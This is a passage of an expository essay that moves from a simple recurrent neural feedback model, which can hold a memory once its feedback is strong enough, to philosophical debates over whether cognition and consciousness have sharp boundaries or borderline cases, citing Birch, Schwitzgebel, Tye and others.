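Activity stops changing when the right side equals zero, which means that x = S(wx + I). To see how many such resting states there can be, consider how steeply the right side rises or falls as x increases:

slope = −1 + w × S × (1 − S)

The product S × (1 − S) is largest when S is ½, where it equals ¼, so the slope cannot be greater than w/4 − 1.

If w is less than 4, the slope is always negative, so the right side falls from above zero at x = 0 to below zero at x = 1 and crosses zero exactly once. The cell therefore has one resting state and always returns to it. This is still true when w is exactly 4, because the curve levels off only at a single point.

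If w is greater than 4, the right side can fall, rise and fall again, and with suitable input it crosses zero three times. The two outer crossings are stable resting states, and the middle one is a tipping point between them. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) derives the same threshold from an equivalent equation. By Beer's formula, a cell with w = 8 has two stable states when its input is between about −5.07 and −2.93.

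Suppose a cell with weak feedback has w = 2 and I = −1, and a cell with strong feedback has w = 8 and I = −4. The strong-feedback cell starts in its lower state. Both then receive an extra input of 2, which lasts long enough for them to settle and then stops:

| Cell | Activity before | Activity during the extra input | Activity long afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback (w = 2) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
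| Strong feedback (w = 8) | 0.02 | Almost 1 | 0.98 |

The weak-feedback cell's activity returns to its starting level and keeps no trace of the input, while the strong-feedback cell stays active and so has a memory of it. The same equation describes both cells, and evolution could get from the first to the second by strengthening the feedback a little at a time.

### What the equation leaves out

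Beer calls this kind of network a "toy model", and it is much simpler than a nervous system. For example, the equation has no noise. When w is 4.1 and I is −2.05, the two stable states are about 0.37 and 0.63, and the tipping point between them is 0.5. A random disturbance of just over 0.13 could therefore erase the memory. When w is 8, it takes a disturbance of nearly 0.5. The equation has an exact threshold at w = 4, but in a noisy brain a *useful* memory would appear gradually as the feedback grew stronger.

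Brains also have many cells, which can support one another. Suppose that each cell in a group excites itself with a strength of 1 and every other cell with a strength of 0.5. If all n cells are equally active, each receives:

total feedback = 1 + 0.5 × (n − 1)

Seven cells give a total of 4, and eight give 4.5. With suitable input, eight cells can hold a memory in their activity but seven cannot, so in this case adding neurons of the same kind is enough to produce a new ability.

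But this happens only because every new cell joins the loop. If the cells form a feed-forward chain, with no feedback, each cell's activity settles at a level that depends on the cell before it. For a given input, the chain has only one resting state, however many cells it has. It could still store information in another way, such as by changing the strength of its connections, but its activity could not hold a memory as the loop's does.

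Holding a state is also far from thinking, since even a light switch stays on after someone lets go of it. Unlike the activity in the fruit fly's compass, x does not represent anything in the world, and nothing in the equation uses x to make a choice.

### Amount and organisation

Growth can force a change in organisation. The nematode has roughly 7,000 connections among 302 neurons, so on average each neuron connects directly to at most about one in 13 of the others. A human neuron with 10,000 connections can directly reach only about one in 8.5 million of the others, so a human brain cannot be just an enlarged nematode brain. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that growth pushes neurons in different regions further apart, which can lead to a more modular brain, with more distinct groups of cells. Cross and colleagues cite a suggestion that the huge populations of neurons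 in primate brains may allow different kinds of recurrent processes from those in a spider.

Experiments on brain tissue grown from stem cells also suggest that arrangement matters. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (Boyd, 2024) describes a study in which pieces of tissue resembling the cortex produced complex nested rhythms, but simpler balls of neural cells did not. The researchers suspected that a spherical arrangement was not enough to produce these rhythms. The tissues may have differed in other ways, and such rhythms are not evidence of thought.

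Gradual growth can explain how an animal makes finer distinctions, stores more and holds information for longer. It can even produce a new kind of activity if the added neurons strengthen an existing feedback loop. But the number of neurons alone does not determine whether there is a loop, what its activity represents, or whether that activity can influence a choice. A knee-jerk pathway with a million extra motor neurons would still only make the leg kick. Planning a route required changes in how neurons connect, though these could have evolved a few connections at a time.

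## Whether the line could be sharp at all

Many people deny that there is a sharp line because brains evolve and grow in small steps, but this argument proves less than it seems to. If evolution wired up brains a few connections at a time, there may never have been a first animal that could think. Every animal closely resembles its parents, so it seems odd that an animal could think if its parents wholly lacked the capacity. It seems just as odd that an embryo, whose brain grows cell by cell, could gain the capacity all at once.

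### The heap

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An animal with no neurons cannot think.
2. If an animal cannot think, a nearly identical animal with one more neuron or connection cannot think either.
3. Therefore no animal can think, however many neurons and connections it has.

Suppose that one neuron cannot think, and that adding a single neuron never turns a system that can't think into one that can. It follows that no number of neurons can think. People can think, so something in the argument is wrong. Philosophers have known this puzzle since antiquity as the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap. The puzzle is a problem for anyone who rejects a sharp line, because they want to claim that no single neuron ever makes the difference, and in standard logic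 that claim leads to the conclusion that people can't think.

One response is to accept that the line is exact but that nobody can find it. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think a heap needs some exact minimum number of grains. Suppose the number is 5,000. Someone who calls 5,000 grains a heap is right, but they would have called 4,999 grains a heap too, so their correct answer is partly luck and doesn't count as knowledge. On this view, there was a first animal that could think, but no biologist could identify it.

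Another solution allows borderline cases. Suppose that "heap" could acceptably mean at least 20 grains, at least 30 or at least 40. Ten grains are not a heap on any of these meanings and 50 are a heap on all of them, but 25 are a heap on only one, which makes them a borderline case. Each meaning has an exact cut-off, so step 2 is false on all three. But the cut-offs differ, so we can reject step 2 without claiming that one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap.

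The argument from small steps does not rule out an exact line, let alone a steep change or a new kind of organisation. Sometimes a small step does make a difference, as when slightly stronger feedback lets a cell hold a memory. But nobody has found an exact value of any quantity at which thought begins.

### Perception and thought

Borderline cases of perception and thought are fairly easy to accept. Once an experimenter has measured how much a young midwife toad relies on the real size of its prey, no fact about the toad seems to be missing. An epistemicist would still insist on an exact cut-off, but it would lie in the meaning of "perceives", and nothing special would happen in the toad at that point.

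Biologists face a similar problem in deciding what counts as alive. In *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, Malaterre (2024) notes that some giant viruses are larger and genetically more complex than the smallest bacteria, while some bacteria have lost so many functions that researchers question whether they are alive. He leaves open whether there is a threshold, but argues that it could only lie at a much finer level of detail than the everyday contrast between living and inert things. Similarly, we cannot infer from the obvious difference between a frog's spinal cord and a person planning a drive whether there is an exact line somewhere among intermediate cases such as toads and flies.

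Some gradualists, including the biologist Michael Levin, go further and reject any firm distinction between minds and mere mechanisms. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin ranks systems by "persuadability", meaning the best way to change what they do. Changing a mechanical clock's behaviour requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, an animal can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. For Levin, cognition is whatever processing between perception and action lets a system reach beyond the present moment, for example through memory. He sees no absolute difference between knowing something and "knowing" it in scare quotes.

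By that definition, a mouse's isolated spinal cord has cognition, since it remembers where to hold a leg. Nejad Kourki cites a warning from Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims that if "memory" covers everything from synaptic changes to gene regulation, it becomes unclear what separates cognition from the rest of life. If "cognition" applies to every adaptive process, it cannot help explain why *Portia* can choose a route in advance and a spinal frog cannot.

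Levin has a partial answer, because his scale does distinguish between systems. He warns against crediting thermostats with hopes and dreams, since doing so doesn't help to predict or control them. But then a system's place on the scale explains its behaviour, and calling everything on the scale cognitive adds little. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims would let comparative research, rather than a definition, determine how far cognition extends. Someone who rejects a sharp line can still deny that some systems are cognitive, just as we can distinguish orange from red although one shades into the other.

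### Where experience begins

Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, compares two books that give almost opposite accounts of how consciousness evolved, although both use the word in the same sense. In *Metazoa* (2020), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith finds some form of experience in octopuses and probably in hermit crabs. In *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that human consciousness evolved recently, and that brains functioned long before any were conscious.

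Godfrey-Smith starts from the feeling of being present in a scene. He connects it with having a point of view, which requires an animal to model itself as moving through a stable world. To do this, the animal must distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from those with other causes. He also gives weight to rhythms that synchronise activity across the brain. Birch objects that the nematode has a simple version of both, in its steering and its brain-wide activity, and that we can easily suppose these happen without any feeling.

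LeDoux assumes that an animal's behaviour is unconscious until someone shows otherwise. He thinks a conscious creature must represent its own mental states, and he treats people's reports of their experiences as the best evidence. He allows that other mammals, and perhaps birds, might have a simple form of consciousness. Birch replies that verbal reports are only a starting point, just as people first judged temperature by touch and later built thermometers that could correct those judgments. He would look for signs of consciousness that appear and disappear together across species, such as ignition and learning across a time gap.

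Godfrey-Smith thinks that consciousness evolved in tiny increments, like other complex adaptations, and that for a time it was neither clearly present nor clearly absent. But this gradualist view does not determine where in evolution this happened. LeDoux could accept that consciousness developed gradually and still place the whole process among mammals and birds. The two mainly disagree about what consciousness requires and what to assume when evidence is missing.

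Birch is torn about gradualism. He thinks materialists, who hold that consciousness is wholly physical, probably have to accept gradualism, because it would be arbitrary for consciousness to start suddenly between a parent and its offspring. But he cannot make sense of a creature that neither definitely feels nor definitely does not.

### The case against borderline consciousness

Many philosophers share Birch's difficulty. A patient may be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but *The Negative Semantic Argument* says it is still "definitely, determinately, like something" to be partly awake.

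Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, turns this intuition into an argument. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. To fully grasp a vague concept, we must be able to conceive of its borderline cases.
2. To do that, we must be able to imagine a series that runs gradually from clear non-cases to clear cases, as heads with less and less hair run from not bald to bald.
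3. Nothing can play the part of hair for consciousness. Having a point of view already implies being conscious, and brain structure is not part of the concept, which leaves open whether consciousness is physical at all.
4. Therefore we cannot conceive of borderline consciousness, and the concept is sharp.

Jonathan Simon shares the conclusion but not the argument. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), objects that Antony's conditions, as stated, are so weak that almost any concept would meet them, while a stronger version might rule out even "bald". Simon's own argument relies on zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences:

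1. Every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. Among ordinary European men, "178 centimetres tall" does this for "tall".
2. Zombies are conceivable. No physical description by itself therefore rules out that a creature is definitely a zombie, so none can show that it is borderline conscious.
3. No other kind of description shows this either.
4. Therefore nothing is borderline conscious.

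For step 3, Simon considers several candidates. Calling a creature "borderline conscious" asserts what the description has to show. Saying that it feels either pain or nothing, but that it is vague which, raises the same problem about pain. Another candidate is a person in headphones who hears quieter and quieter sounds until she is no longer sure that she hears anything. But she might stop consciously hearing them at an exact moment that she fails to notice.

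Many standard objections to zombie arguments do not affect Simon, because he needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible. Step 1 is easier to doubt. In 1750 nobody could have described a virus in a way that showed why it was a borderline case of life, but that is no evidence that all viruses were then clearly alive or clearly not. Simon accepts that people may one day have words that describe borderline consciousness. This concedes a lot, since his opponents admit that they cannot describe it well now.

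Schwitzgebel replies that both arguments require us to imagine what a borderline state would be like, which is impossible because there is nothing definite that it would be like. Anything we manage to imagine is therefore a clear case of consciousness. Similarly, someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would never see a borderline case of baldness, even if the crowd contained some. If fully grasping a vague concept requires understanding its borderline cases, Schwitzgebel is willing to say that nobody yet fully grasps the concept of consciousness.

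### Four options and what they cost

This reply only makes room for borderline consciousness. Schwitzgebel's reason for believing in it is that the alternatives are worse.

| View | What it must accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Nobody has ever consciously felt a pinch |
| Everything is conscious (panpsychism) | There is something it is like to be an electron |
| There is a sharp line | One animal is conscious and a nearly identical one is not |
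| There are borderline cases | Some creatures are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not |

He thinks the two extreme views mostly postpone the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. A panpsychist still has to say which collections of particles are conscious as wholes. If all are, then every particle in your body belongs to an absurdly large number of conscious subjects, some scattered across the universe. If only some are, we still have to ask whether the line between them and the rest is sharp. Someone who denies that consciousness exists still needs a word for what distinguishes feeling a pinch from digesting food, and that word will have a boundary too.

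Defenders of a sharp line can say that consciousness arrives all at once, like ice when water freezes, though freezing takes time and so isn't perfectly sharp either. Freezing also changes many of water's properties together, and Schwitzgebel finds no such general change as people fall asleep, as a foetus develops, or from one species to the next. A defender could reply that consciousness starts abruptly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, but consciousness would then seem to have almost no effect.

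Alternatively, consciousness might begin as a speck, which would explain why nobody notices the line. Owning one penny is different from owning nothing, but it barely changes what you can buy. However, it is hard to find an animal with only a speck of consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. The remaining candidates are something as simple as a thermostat, and calling that conscious is close to panpsychism, or an animal with rich senses and almost no experience.

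Schwitzgebel allows that people often become conscious of something suddenly, as the experiments on faint sounds suggest, but he needs only some exceptions. In the later essay *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he suggests that there could be half-ignitions, in which information reaches some parts of a system but not others. His other candidates include land snails, people drifting in or out of dreamless sleep, and the feeling of your feet in your shoes when you are not attending to it.

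His argument is persuasive for anyone who thinks consciousness consists in something physical that comes in degrees. It has less force against dualists, who think consciousness is something beyond the physical. They could posit a law of nature under which experience begins at an exact level of complexity, much as other laws contain exact numbers. Such a law would be strange, and nobody has evidence for one, but the argument from small steps does not rule it out.

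Borderline cases also complicate an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about replacing neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. He argued that if experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. He found both implausible and concluded that experience would probably survive. Mogensen (2025) argues in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that if borderline consciousness is possible, experience need not end at one particular replacement, so rejecting a sudden end does not show that experience survives.

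### Tye's compromise

The philosopher Michael Tye tries to combine a gradual evolutionary history with a kind of consciousness that has no borderline cases. He had previously thought that consciousness was simply vague, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). David Papineau explains and criticises the new view in a review of Tye's 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

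Tye accepts that the physical states that might make up consciousness come in degrees, and that nobody can conceive of a borderline case of consciousness. He concludes that consciousness must have a sharp ingredient, which he calls consciousness*. It has no content, and it never had to evolve because the most basic particles of matter have it. On his view, brains did evolve gradually, and a creature has experiences like ours when consciousness* passes from its particles to representations that are ready to guide action and thought. Tye compares this with a play, which may not be elegant even if every act is.

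Tye therefore has to accept a form of panpsychism, and it is doubtful that he gains much from it. He admits that a representation can be a borderline case of being ready to guide action. If a creature with such a representation is borderline conscious, then there are borderline cases of consciousness, which had seemed inconceivable. If consciousness* instead either passes to the whole creature or does not, the line is arbitrary, which is Tye's own objection to materialist views.

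Papineau would rather give up the assumption that consciousness is sharp. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life depended on a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. Perhaps the feeling that consciousness must be on or off is left over from a similar belief in something non-physical. Tye answers that giving up the vital force was harmless, whereas it would be absurd to say that experience never existed. But Papineau is suggesting only that people have been wrong about what experience is, not that it never existed.

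### Acting without an answer

In his later book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch considers how people should treat animals when nobody can settle whether they are sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to design precautions. His candidates include octopuses, crabs and insects. He thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate, because that depends on values as well as evidence. Where the evidence is too weak, he may recommend more research first.

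This approach is easiest to apply when there is a fact that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that crabs feel pain when a restaurant boils them, and it boils 1,000 a year:

expected number that suffer = 0.2 × 1,000 = 200

If the line is sharp, the true number is either 1,000 or 0, and better evidence could bring the estimate closer to it. If crabs are borderline cases, there may be no true number to estimate, just as counting the hairs of a man with thinning hair would not settle whether he is bald.

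Peter Carruthers, who credits bees with beliefs, argued in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious, and that this does not matter. Birch finds the moral consequences more troubling. If moral status depends on consciousness, there might also be no fact about whether it is wrong to drop a lobster into boiling water. He suggests that materialists may need a theory in which moral status comes in degrees.

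In practice, people rarely know whether they are missing a fact or there is none to find. Stunning a crab before boiling it is a sensible precaution either way, if it costs little. The difference matters more for research. If there is a hidden fact about whether crabs feel pain, a good enough experiment might reveal it. If there is not, experiments can still show how closely crabs resemble animals that clearly feel pain, but people would have to decide how much that resemblance should count.
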